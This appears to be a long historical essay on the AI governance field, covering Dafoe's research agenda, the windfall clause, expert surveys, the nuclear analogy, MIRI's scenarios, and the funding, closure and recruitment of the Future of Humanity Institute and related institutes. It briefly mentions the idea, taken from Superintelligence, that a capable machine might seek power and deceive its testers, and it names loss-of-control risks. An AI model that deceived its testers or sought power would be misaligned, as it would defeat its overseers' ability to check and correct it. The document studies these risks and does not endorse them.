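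The approach in *Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* is less neutral than it looks. The paper tries to stay neutral among views and interests that are common "amongst influential actors", which leaves out people with little influence. It also suggests that it could be wise to favour paths that give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, in case somebody has to stabilise the world. A country that expected another actor to gain that advantage would not favour those paths. In *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader on the forum LessWrong could not tell what the paper was for or how much of the subject its list covered, and guessed that Bostrom was setting up a policy group led by Dafoe.

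### Dafoe's agenda

Dafoe came to lead FHI's Governance of AI Program. In a 2017 talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, he called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy", and in July of that year he finished the first draft of a research agenda. That date suggests Sandberg had grounds for saying the field already had a plan in 2017. Version 1.0 of the agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), is 53 pages long and consists largely of questions.

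To motivate his research questions, Dafoe imagines that within a year a leading laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in 6 to 24 months, in areas such as hacking, persuasion or AI research. He asks what the laboratory and governments would wish they had already worked out. His list of possible catastrophes is broader than the one in *Superintelligence*. Besides AI that does not share human values, it includes lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, and competition that forces everyone to sacrifice what they value to keep up. He describes all four as externalities, the economist's term for harms that fall on people other than those who cause them.

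Dafoe divides the research into three clusters and explains them by comparison with building a city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, AI politics is like the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance is like the master plan.

In the technical cluster, he first wants to know whether AI will improve rapidly at many tasks at once. If it does, research on the order in which dangerous abilities will arrive is largely wasted. He then asks how performance depends on computing power, data, talent and money, which is the kind of relationship that economists call a production function. He wants another one for safety:

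- If preventing a catastrophe adds only 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of a system, he considers the problem easy.
- At 10 to 100 per cent, the outcome depends on whether developers have the right incentives.
- Above 100 per cent, the world may need extreme measures.

Armstrong's race model had simply assumed that each unit of safety costs a unit of capability. Dafoe made that exchange rate something to investigate.

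The questions about politics are closest to existing social science. On domestic affairs, he asks, "Will AI-enabled surveillance, persuasion, and robotics make totalitarian systems more capable and resilient?" Autonomous weapons, for instance, could let a dictator suppress a revolt without the consent of soldiers, who have sometimes prevented this by refusing to take part. On the world economy, he asks whether a few firms will capture most of the profits and how countries without such firms will respond. On security, he asks, "could a team retain its lead by closing off its research?" This is Bostrom's question about openness, asked from the leading team's point of view.

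Dafoe also lists conditions that should make an international agreement on AI more likely:

1. The parties see large gains from agreeing, or large risks from failing to.
2. They otherwise trust each other.
3. They agree on what compliance would consist of.
4. Others can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
5. A party that keeps its word loses little if another cheats.
6. The temptation to cheat is low.

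He thought AI looked worse than other technologies on the last four conditions. He thought it might do better on the first, if governments came to fear an unrestricted race, and on the second, because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative compared with those in earlier arms races. He made that judgement in 2018, but the list is useful because researchers can check each condition separately and see which have changed.

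The third cluster starts with the question "What would we cooperate to build if we could?" It covers the values a global system should serve, the institutions that could serve them, and how to prevent a dictator from seizing power or a majority from oppressing others. Dafoe admits this was the least developed part of the agenda. He advises the field to recruit political scientists, who have long studied constitutions, rather than reinvent their subject.

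*Superintelligence* supplied much of the agenda's starting material. Dafoe recommends four of its chapters as an overview of the field and adopts the book's account of why a capable machine might seek power and deceive its testers. Most of what he adds comes from international relations, including the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe, and the commitment problem, in which two states would both gain from an agreement but neither can trust the other to keep it. Bostrom had argued that developers should collaborate. These concepts help explain why developers might fail to do so even if all of them wanted to, and a large literature applies them to past cases.

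Dafoe wrote the agenda for scholars, officials and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, many of them effective altruists. He says that his focus on extreme risks does not mean he thinks them probable. He chooses questions by whether they are important, tractable and neglected, the same tests effective altruists use to choose causes.

### Sharing the gains

One line of work began with a suggestion in *Superintelligence* that a company could promise to share with all humanity any profits above some enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars a year. Dafoe argued on economic grounds that such a promise may be easier to obtain before the wealth exists, because people discount the distant future, an extra dollar matters less to the very rich, and nobody yet knows who will get the wealth.

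An early promise can be cheap. For a hypothetical firm that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $100 billion in twenty years, the expected cost is $100 million, or about $26 million today when discounted at 7 per cent a year.

Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors, among them Flynn and Dafoe, turned the idea into a legal proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A firm would sign a contract to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. Profits would be measured as a share of gross world product, and the donation rate would rise as they grew. In 2020, 1 per cent of gross world product was more than $800 billion, several times the largest annual profit that any company had reported. O'Keefe and his colleagues concluded that directors could probably sign such a contract without breaching their duties to shareholders under the law of Delaware, where many American companies are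 registered, because courts there already tolerate corporate philanthropy.

The proposal contains a design and a legal argument, but no evidence that firms would sign or pay. The clause is unlikely to take effect, which makes the promise cheap but also gives a firm little reason to think hard about it. If the clause did take effect, the firm might by then be the richest organisation on earth and very difficult to sue.

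### Misuse

The second line concerned people who would use AI to do harm, a danger that does not depend on superintelligence. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 others, came out in February 2018. It grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford a year earlier and was under way before Dafoe drafted his agenda, so it was not a product of that agenda. Dafoe cites it, though, and both came from the same circle.

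The group considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It reasoned that AI makes skilled labour cheap and lets attackers act at a distance. Existing attacks should then become more common, new kinds should become possible, and attacks should become better targeted and harder to trace. For example, an email fraud that once required hours of research on each victim could be aimed at thousands of people. The report applies this reasoning to digital, physical and political security, and illustrates it with invented scenarios. In one, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot, which works normally in a ministry until it recognises the minister's face and explodes.

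The report's recommendations include closer work between officials and technical researchers, and more attention by researchers to how others could misuse their results. The second recommendation returns to the question of whether to publish results, with criminals rather than rival laboratories as the concern. The report relies on expert discussion, so it can show that an attack is conceivable but not how often it will happen.

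### When will it come?

The surveys on timing also began before the agenda. In 2016 Katja Grace, Dafoe and three colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, about a fifth of those they approached. The combined answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Grace and her colleagues also asked some respondents when machines could take over every occupation, and those answers implied a 50% chance within 122 years. Since an occupation is a set of tasks, the two dates should be close, and the gap between them shows how much such forecasts depend on wording.

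Dafoe used the figures on his opening page, reporting a chance of about 10 per cent within a decade and 25 per cent within two. He warns in a footnote that they are not especially reliable, because the respondents were not experts in forecasting. He also reports that most respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction.

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Taken together, the respondents gave an even chance that AI could outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Their date for an even chance that all occupations could be automated moved from 2164 to 2116. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

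A thirteen-year shift in forecasts within one year is better evidence of how opinion reacts to new products than of when the technology will arrive. For governance, the surveys are more useful for showing that concern about catastrophe extended well beyond Bostrom's circle and into the profession that builds the systems, though worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

### The Baruch Plan and the nuclear analogy

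The clearest example of a question in the agenda leading to a study is about the international control of atomic energy. Dafoe described four possible bodies for AI, from weakest to strongest. The first would set safety standards, the second would also carry out inspections, the third could enforce the rules itself, and the fourth would have a monopoly on the dangerous technology. In 1946 the United States had proposed something like the fourth to the United Nations, in the Baruch Plan. Dafoe asked what could be learned from the plan's failure, and in 2021 he and the historian Waqar Zaidi published a study of that question.

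*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises Zaidi and Dafoe's findings on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the bomb made leaders consider proposals that would normally have looked naive. Support for these proposals faded as the Cold War began, governments defended their sovereignty and domestic politicians manoeuvred. Secrecy also hampered discussion inside governments and undermined the trust that an agreement needed.

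In Armstrong's model, teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities take the fewest risks, which supports withholding research. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at FHI, found that Soviet spies penetrated even the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. He concluded that a leading AI project would probably not keep its secrets either, so it should not leave safety work until the last moment. Grace, who studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret before the war, judged his success limited or ambiguous. The historical studies therefore support secrecy less than the model does, though Zaidi and Dafoe concede that they are reasoning from a single case.

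Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched databases and the web for work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reviewed 43 pieces. She sorts them into four groups: early control of a new technology, strategy between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Many authors discuss an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, but most of them also stress its limits. Software is harder to find than uranium, private companies lead the research, and no AI disaster has drawn attention to the danger as Hiroshima did. Several therefore propose monitoring specialised chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers.

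Critics say that the two technologies differ too much for the comparison to help. Hatz answers that researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, make bold proposals respectable, and identify what will fail. On her account, even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. Almost any comparison would meet that standard. Her selection also favours the analogy, because she included only works that engage closely with a nuclear case and make recommendations. The review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but it cannot show that they would have learned less from aviation or finance.

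### Later maps of the field

By 2023 the field was large enough to need a guide. Matthijs Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, covers work on "existing and future AI systems", whereas Dafoe had used "advanced AI" to mean systems much more capable than those of 2018. Maas also includes studies whose authors had no interest in advanced AI, if the work helps answer some of the field's questions. Dafoe mostly asked what might happen, while Maas also examines how each kind of actor, from chip suppliers to the media, could shape AI and how others could influence its decisions. He also collects concrete proposals, including licences for developers, pauses in development and controls on computing power.

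Maas estimates that he captured at most about 70 per cent of the work on many of the questions, partly because much of it was unpublished. He also found more organised work on what the problem is than on what to do about it. Both are weaknesses in a field that wanted to guide governments, the first because outsiders cannot check unpublished research.

The field broadened partly in response to complaints about what the early agenda had left out. Dafoe's 2018 agenda has no section on fairness, privacy, accountability or the many laws that already applied to AI. It mentions that Google's software had labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, but only as an example of a local fix that would not carry over to other systems. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the usual division between near-term and long-term research mixed up several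 things, including how capable a system is, how extreme its effects are and how certain they are. Present systems can have lasting effects, so researchers concerned about the distant future have reason to study them.

Dafoe himself moved in this direction. In slides (2019), he put fairness and privacy alongside safety and alignment, and in a handbook chapter (2022) in *AI Governance*, he argued for an "expansive ambitious scope". However, his agenda lists eleven of the desiderata from his paper with Bostrom and Flynn but omits the welfare of artificial minds, even though the three had warned in that paper that competition between countries could erode protections for digital workers.

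MIRI took the opposite approach. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) catalogue about 400 research questions for the institute and address them to American national security officials as well as researchers. They organise the questions around four scenarios. In the first, countries build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use it. In the second, the American government races to control AI worldwide. In the third, the present light regulation continues. In the fourth, states hold each other back by threatening sabotage, an idea similar to one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each scenario as follows.

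| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they favour the halt because they assume countries have agreed to it. The authors list the difficulty of reaching that agreement as a drawback, but the table has no row for a failed attempt.

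Barnett and Scher's questions are much narrower than Dafoe's. He asked what routes there might be out of a race, while they ask which computers inspectors would need to monitor after a halt and how long a country would take to produce its own AI chips. An engineer or an intelligence analyst could start on either of these questions. Barnett and Scher also state a preference, whereas Dafoe told readers not to expect strong advice about priorities.

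The MIRI agenda has no chapter on inequality, employment or the ideal form of global government. Dafoe had already said that questions about domestic politics matter less if human-level AI is less than ten years away. Barnett and Scher think that machines smarter than the smartest people might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, so by Dafoe's reasoning they had grounds to leave out much of that material. A reader who expects slower progress would have equally good grounds to include it.

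## The institutes and the money behind them

The field had far too few people to work on all the questions in the agendas. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, reported in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that FHI and MIRI each had an annual budget of about $1 million, and that only a couple of other organisations, all new, worked on the subject. By 2020, a single funder had committed about $115 million to it.

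One explanation for this growth is that a text persuades a donor, the donor pays for an institute, the institute hires researchers, and some of them leave to found their own institutes. The history of FHI, the best-documented case, fits the later steps well. But FHI's first donor did not need a text to persuade him, and its largest donor responded mainly to what other people thought of the text.

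### FHI's first decade

The first donor was James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a 2024 history by the journalist Ough, reports that Martin and Bostrom met in the early 2000s. The philosopher Julian Savulescu later told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. Martin already shared Bostrom's outlook and thought of this as a "make or break century". In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. FHI received £1.3 million from Martin's school at Oxford between 2006 and 2012, about 2 per cent of that sum.

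In its early years, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had little money and only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg recalls that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics just to pay the bills. The European Union funded their first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008. Between 2013 and 2016, the reinsurer Amlin contributed £0.9 million for research on whether insurers' reliance on the same imperfect models of catastrophes could cause a crisis like that of 2007–8. Sandberg considers the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it over to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

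Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 to the Martin School, 20 per cent to Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. These shares match the sums he lists in the same footnote, which total a little over £4 million. But they add up to 100 per cent without counting the EU project, the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, or a €2 million grant from the European Research Council. The breakdown therefore understates how much of FHI's funding came from public money and competitive grants.

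### How a sceptical funder changed its mind

Open Philanthropy, which gave FHI most of its later money, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, was at first a critic, and he described how his views changed in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long personal document from 2016.

In 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, Karnofsky first heard about the danger from AI from people who also pointed him to Bostrom's argument for reducing existential risk. He found the idea fascinating, but hardly any relevant experts endorsed it, and he assumed they had strong objections that they weren't bothering to state. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, in which he objected that future AI could be a tool that people use rather than an agent that pursues goals. He guessed that the experts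 had a similar objection.

He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. By June 2014, a month before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, he was already moving towards Bostrom's position. He wrote that month that the lack of activity was probably a mistake and that, if so, he hoped to make the cause a priority.

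Karnofsky nevertheless calls the book's publication, and the general reaction to it, his "most dramatic update". He had skimmed it before its release and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving machines goals that match human values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. He had assumed that experts had a rebuttal, and he changed his mind because they did not produce one when the book came out.

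The second event was a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and three others had founded the institute the year before. Open Philanthropy paused its investigation to wait for the conference, and Karnofsky saw the reports from it as another major reason to think he had been wrong. He thought the open letter that followed was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of Bostrom.

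He gives other reasons for the funder's decision besides the book and the conference. Progress in deep learning and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, led him to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. He had also come to think better of effective altruists, and MIRI had improved its operations.

Soon after the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants. The institute invited proposals and planned to distribute about $6 million in the first round. Open Philanthropy reviewed the applications and added $1,186,000 in August 2015, according to *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, the grant record from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy said it valued the additional projects and the chance to support the field's first formal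 call for proposals. FHI's $1.8 million was about a quarter of the combined $7.2 million.

Karnofsky then worried that the book and the conference that had convinced him might also have convinced other donors, so that the cause would no longer need his money. Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey of the field from Daniel Dewey, who had worked on AI safety at FHI. In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority that year, because he rated it extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. He described this as a larger bet than Open Philanthropy was placing on any other area, though not necessarily in money.

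Karnofsky could make the bet without accepting all of Bostrom's argument. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he called the technology that concerned him "transformative AI", which he defined roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could do this without superintelligence or a sudden leap in ability.

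Karnofsky's account is the best evidence that strategic writing led to funding. He wrote it within about two years of the events, he had published his earlier position, and he was admitting a mistake. In the shorter version, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), he also reports that his shift from sceptic to advocate was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's taking on the work. An outside news report from September 2016, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, partly credits the Future of Life Institute with changing his mind, and links the change to a grant for a new centre under Russell. But the report appeared in the same month as Karnofsky's account and may repeat it.

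### Growth and the governance centre

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times the total in Sandberg's breakdown of the previous decade, and much of that grant depended on FHI hiring more people. Researchers could now set up their own teams. FHI started groups on biological risks and on the ethics of future populations, as well as a two-year programme for young researchers. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, and the operations team was putting desks wherever they would fit.

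Dafoe's Governance of AI Program eventually became the largest team. Its annual report for 2018 listed five full-time researchers, a network of affiliates, one and a half project-management posts and more than ten publications. That year it also renamed itself the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), partly to signal its growth. Some of its money came from outside effective altruism. Besides Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which gave $276,000, it thanked the Leverhulme Trust, an old British research charity. A further $250,000 grant, on which it worked with the political scientist Baobao Zhang, came from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, an American fund concerned largely with AI's present effects on society.

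The centre left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation. Sandberg says it wanted to escape restrictions that the Faculty of Philosophy had imposed. Dafoe moved to DeepMind, and Ben Garfinkel later became the centre's director. The last step in the sequence had worked as expected, since FHI had trained a team that could survive without it. FHI closed less than three years after the centre left.

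### Why Oxford closed FHI

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds, although it later allowed some exceptions. Researchers left as their contracts ended, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson also acknowledged FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field". This statement hardly explains the closure, and the university repeated it when Ough sent detailed questions. The chair of the faculty declined an interview. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*,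 a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, also attributes the closure to the faculty, but its evidence is FHI's own statement and Sandberg's report.

The fullest case for the university comes from people who had worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and used the wrong email system. Once they bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter to Bostrom. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar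 but more conventional group in the same faculty, outlasted FHI, so the faculty's rules did not make such work impossible.

FHI's complaints also had substance. Staff once needed 308 emails to get a small grant paid into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it. During the pandemic, a donor offered to fund a worldwide expansion of FHI's Covid-19 forecasts, but the project did not go ahead because accepting the grant and hiring outside programmers proved too difficult.

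The new money seems to have worsened the conflict. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. As long as FHI depended on ordinary academic grants, it had to produce some of what the philosophers valued. Open Philanthropy's grants removed much of that pressure and made the institute larger than the faculty that housed it. FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. According to staff, Oxford did not take this well. The university was still unwilling to administer the 40 researchers that Open Philanthropy could pay for.

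In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence and used a racial slur. The university suspended him, but in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist. By his account, it also told him that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure. The scandal damaged the institute's reputation, but it cannot have caused the hiring freeze, which came more than two years earlier.

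### The other institutes

By the time FHI closed, several other organisations were doing related work. The table lists four of the most prominent.

| Organisation | Started | Founders or first head | Early money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, a philosopher; Martin Rees, an astronomer; Jaan Tallinn | Donations from Tallinn |
| Future of Life Institute, United States | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna and two others | $10 million from Elon Musk |
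| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), Cambridge | 2016 | Huw Price | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | 2019 | Jason Matheny, a former head of an American intelligence research agency | $55 million from Open Philanthropy |

The same few people were involved in several of the institutes. Tallinn helped to found two of the four institutes, Price led both Cambridge centres, and Matheny was a former member of FHI. The field could therefore grow quickly without many new founders, but it is hard to treat each new institute as evidence that more people had independently judged the subject important.

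CFI is a partial exception. Its funder, the Leverhulme Trust, is an established charity that supports research in every academic discipline and has no commitment to longtermism. The Trust was willing to support the subject in 2015, before Open Philanthropy made its large grants to FHI. CFI worked with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and studied the present effects of AI alongside its long-term future.

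The Future of Life Institute, which specialised in bringing people together, held its second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of their own research. The participants agreed on 23 non-binding principles for AI, one of which was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published four years earlier addressed the same concern. FHI researchers attended both conferences, but no record connects the wording of the principle to the model.

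CSET was designed to study technology and national security for policymakers in Washington. Its $55 million grant was more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave FHI in the two grants of 2017 and 2018. Open Philanthropy had also given $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. If Oxford's figure of $115 million for Open Philanthropy's commitments includes the CSET and OpenAI grants, those two account for almost three quarters of it. The institutes that produced most of the early strategic writing received much less than the total suggests.

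Later think tanks are more specialised. In 2021, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London wrote a report with FHI staff on the United Kingdom's preparations for extreme risks. The Institute for Law & AI, which began in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, employs lawyers, including Cullen O'Keefe, who had led the work on the windfall clause. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy followed in 2023.

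### FTX and the funding since

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund, named after his exchange. The fund said it would give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its head, Nick Beckstead, had worked at FHI and Open Philanthropy, and his colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner had interned at FHI. Ough writes that one summer every other person in FHI's building seemed to be travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based.

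FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 (Ough incorrectly says October) after using its customers' money for its own purposes. The fund's staff had resigned the day before. The field, which had briefly had two very large donors, soon had only one again. Some grantees never received the money they had been promised, and others had to consider whether they would need to return money they had already spent. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to repay almost $27 million.

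Smaller funders also depend on individual fortunes. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ether, gave the Future of Life Institute digital coins worth about $665 million on paper, many times Musk's original donation. Tallinn continues to fund AI safety organisations through his own grant programme.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Older work on its website, such as the 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, now has an editor's note about the former name. The organisation said the change was part of a plan to advise more donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, who had supplied most of its money. If the plan works, the money will come from more people, but the same staff will still recommend where much of it goes.

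### Do a few donors set the questions?

A reader might worry that a few rich people decided what a whole field would study. If they did, the research at FHI should have changed when its donors changed.

The early funders who steered FHI's research most directly were the EU and the company Amlin, neither of which had any connection to effective altruism. FHI studied human enhancement with EU funding and insurance models with Amlin's, though its members thought both subjects were less important than the questions they would have chosen. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired its first technical safety researchers that year and the next. When Open Philanthropy made its first large grant in 2017, it chose an institute that had already been working on AI for years, and helped it grow much larger. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few conditions is worth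 more than large sums.

Donors can shape a field by choosing whom to support, even if they never tell researchers what to write. Open Philanthropy made this choice within a small circle, and Bostrom's institute, FHI, helped to form the funder's views before receiving its money. Karnofsky learned about the subject from people who later became effective altruists, paid a former FHI researcher to survey the field, and concluded that nobody had clearly thought harder about the issues than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI. He also called effective altruists the closest thing his organisation had to a "natural peer group" for collaboration and criticism. According to the University of Oxford, an Open Philanthropy officer said that Bostrom's work fed directly into the funder's decisions. The officer also named Bostrom's argument about "astronomical waste", the enormous value lost if humanity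 never reaches its potential, as an important factor in the funder's early interest in the long-run future. By 2020 that area received half of Open Philanthropy's funding.

The circle did allow some dissent. Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments while he was at FHI, and he went on to lead one of the field's main institutes. Part of his criticism was that the arguments had received too little scrutiny given the millions of dollars they had influenced, according to the introduction to his interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

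Karnofsky replies that this kind of philanthropy cannot avoid personal judgement. Open Philanthropy practises what it calls hits-based giving, in which a few great successes are supposed to make up for many failures, and it deliberately gives individual leaders and programme officers wide discretion. He compares Open Philanthropy to an investment firm, whose strategy may reasonably change when its leaders come to see the world differently. He also argues that no established discipline had the relevant expertise in 2016, so he had no body of experts to defer to. He published his reasoning, welcomed criticism from people who rejected effective altruism altogether, and admitted that he might have been wrong to change his mind.

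The point about expertise was strong in 2016, when a funder who waited for a recognised discipline might have waited for decades. It has weakened as the field has grown, because there are now many more specialists to consult, although Open Philanthropy's grants helped create many of their jobs. The comparison with investors was always weaker, because an investor who misjudges a company eventually loses money, while a donor who misjudges the risk of a distant catastrophe may never find out. Karnofsky had once been pessimistic about projects without such feedback, and in 2016 he still thought that effective altruists gave it too little weight.

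In the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, the donors gave up some of this control. Musk and Open Philanthropy decided that their money would go to research on keeping AI beneficial, but a selection panel chose which projects to fund. The winning projects included work on AI's economic effects and autonomous weapons, as well as on giving machines human values.

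## How people were recruited and trained

By 2018 FHI could afford to hire, and its vacancies attracted plenty of interest, but it struggled to find the people it wanted. Sandberg recalls that candidates often seemed too attached to narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with anyone else's. Allan Dafoe had a similar difficulty at FHI's governance centre. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), he described a lunch table full of talented people who wanted to contribute, and said the field was still struggling to build "a career pipeline" that would direct them to suitable problems.

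Interest had grown quickly from almost nothing. Dafoe repeated a story about a doctoral student who ran into their own supervisor at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, where neither had known that the other cared about AI safety. By the Asilomar conference two years later, safety had research agendas and the support of leading laboratories, and several attendees said governance was about where safety had been in 2015. Dafoe thought governance lagged because AI researchers were the first to see the problem, while social scientists and officials were further from the technology.

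AI governance was so new that universities were not yet training graduates for it. People around FHI and effective altruism instead recruited and trained newcomers through books, forums, student groups, careers advice, courses and fellowships.

### From a book to a job

Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, and four colleagues begin their 2024 study of AI safety with an invented computer science undergraduate. She worries about the ethics of her field and joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*. She finds the online forums, decides on a career in reducing the risks from AI, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading safety papers in her spare time. Ahmed and her colleagues say that real people have followed much the same path.

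In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed listed the usual reading as *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism and the long-term future. The readers came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. She did not mention political scientists or historians, although Dafoe's agenda depended on them. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them in. Events in AI also drew some people in. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he came to the subject partly because of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016.

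Many readers went on to LessWrong, the forum that grew out of the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued. According to survey figures in *From Paperclips to Bombs*, 56.5 per cent of the forum's users work in computing and 63.9 per cent accept consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Moderators read every newcomer's first contributions, and other users then vote them up or down. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, admits only people who have earned the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. An unknown student can get detailed comments much faster from a forum than from a journal, but the commenters will mostly share the forum's assumptions.

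Student groups and reading groups recruit less selectively. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post by a community member, complains that some participants skim the readings and become convinced of the conclusions without understanding the arguments, while others notice that they are confused and accept the conclusions anyway. The post gives no figures, and it concedes that people might do useful work without being able to defend the case for it. Another insider post, *Now What?*, mocks the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that recruiting two people like yourself does more good than working alone, which would leave the field with only recruiters if everyone followed it.

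The main source of careers advice is 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation. In its 2018 interview, Dafoe gave tentative advice on AI strategy. He told listeners not to look for the most neglected problem, because nobody yet knew which problems were precise enough to tackle separately. He suggested watching talks from effective altruism conferences to get a sense of the research, then considering which scholars or policymakers they would be most comfortable among. This advice was sensible in an unsettled field, but it also encouraged people to join those they already resembled.

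The interview page recommended eleven resources, nine of which led to FHI's website or to work its staff had written or helped write. That is natural for an interview with an FHI researcher, but it meant that newcomers got the arguments, research questions and careers advice from one small group.

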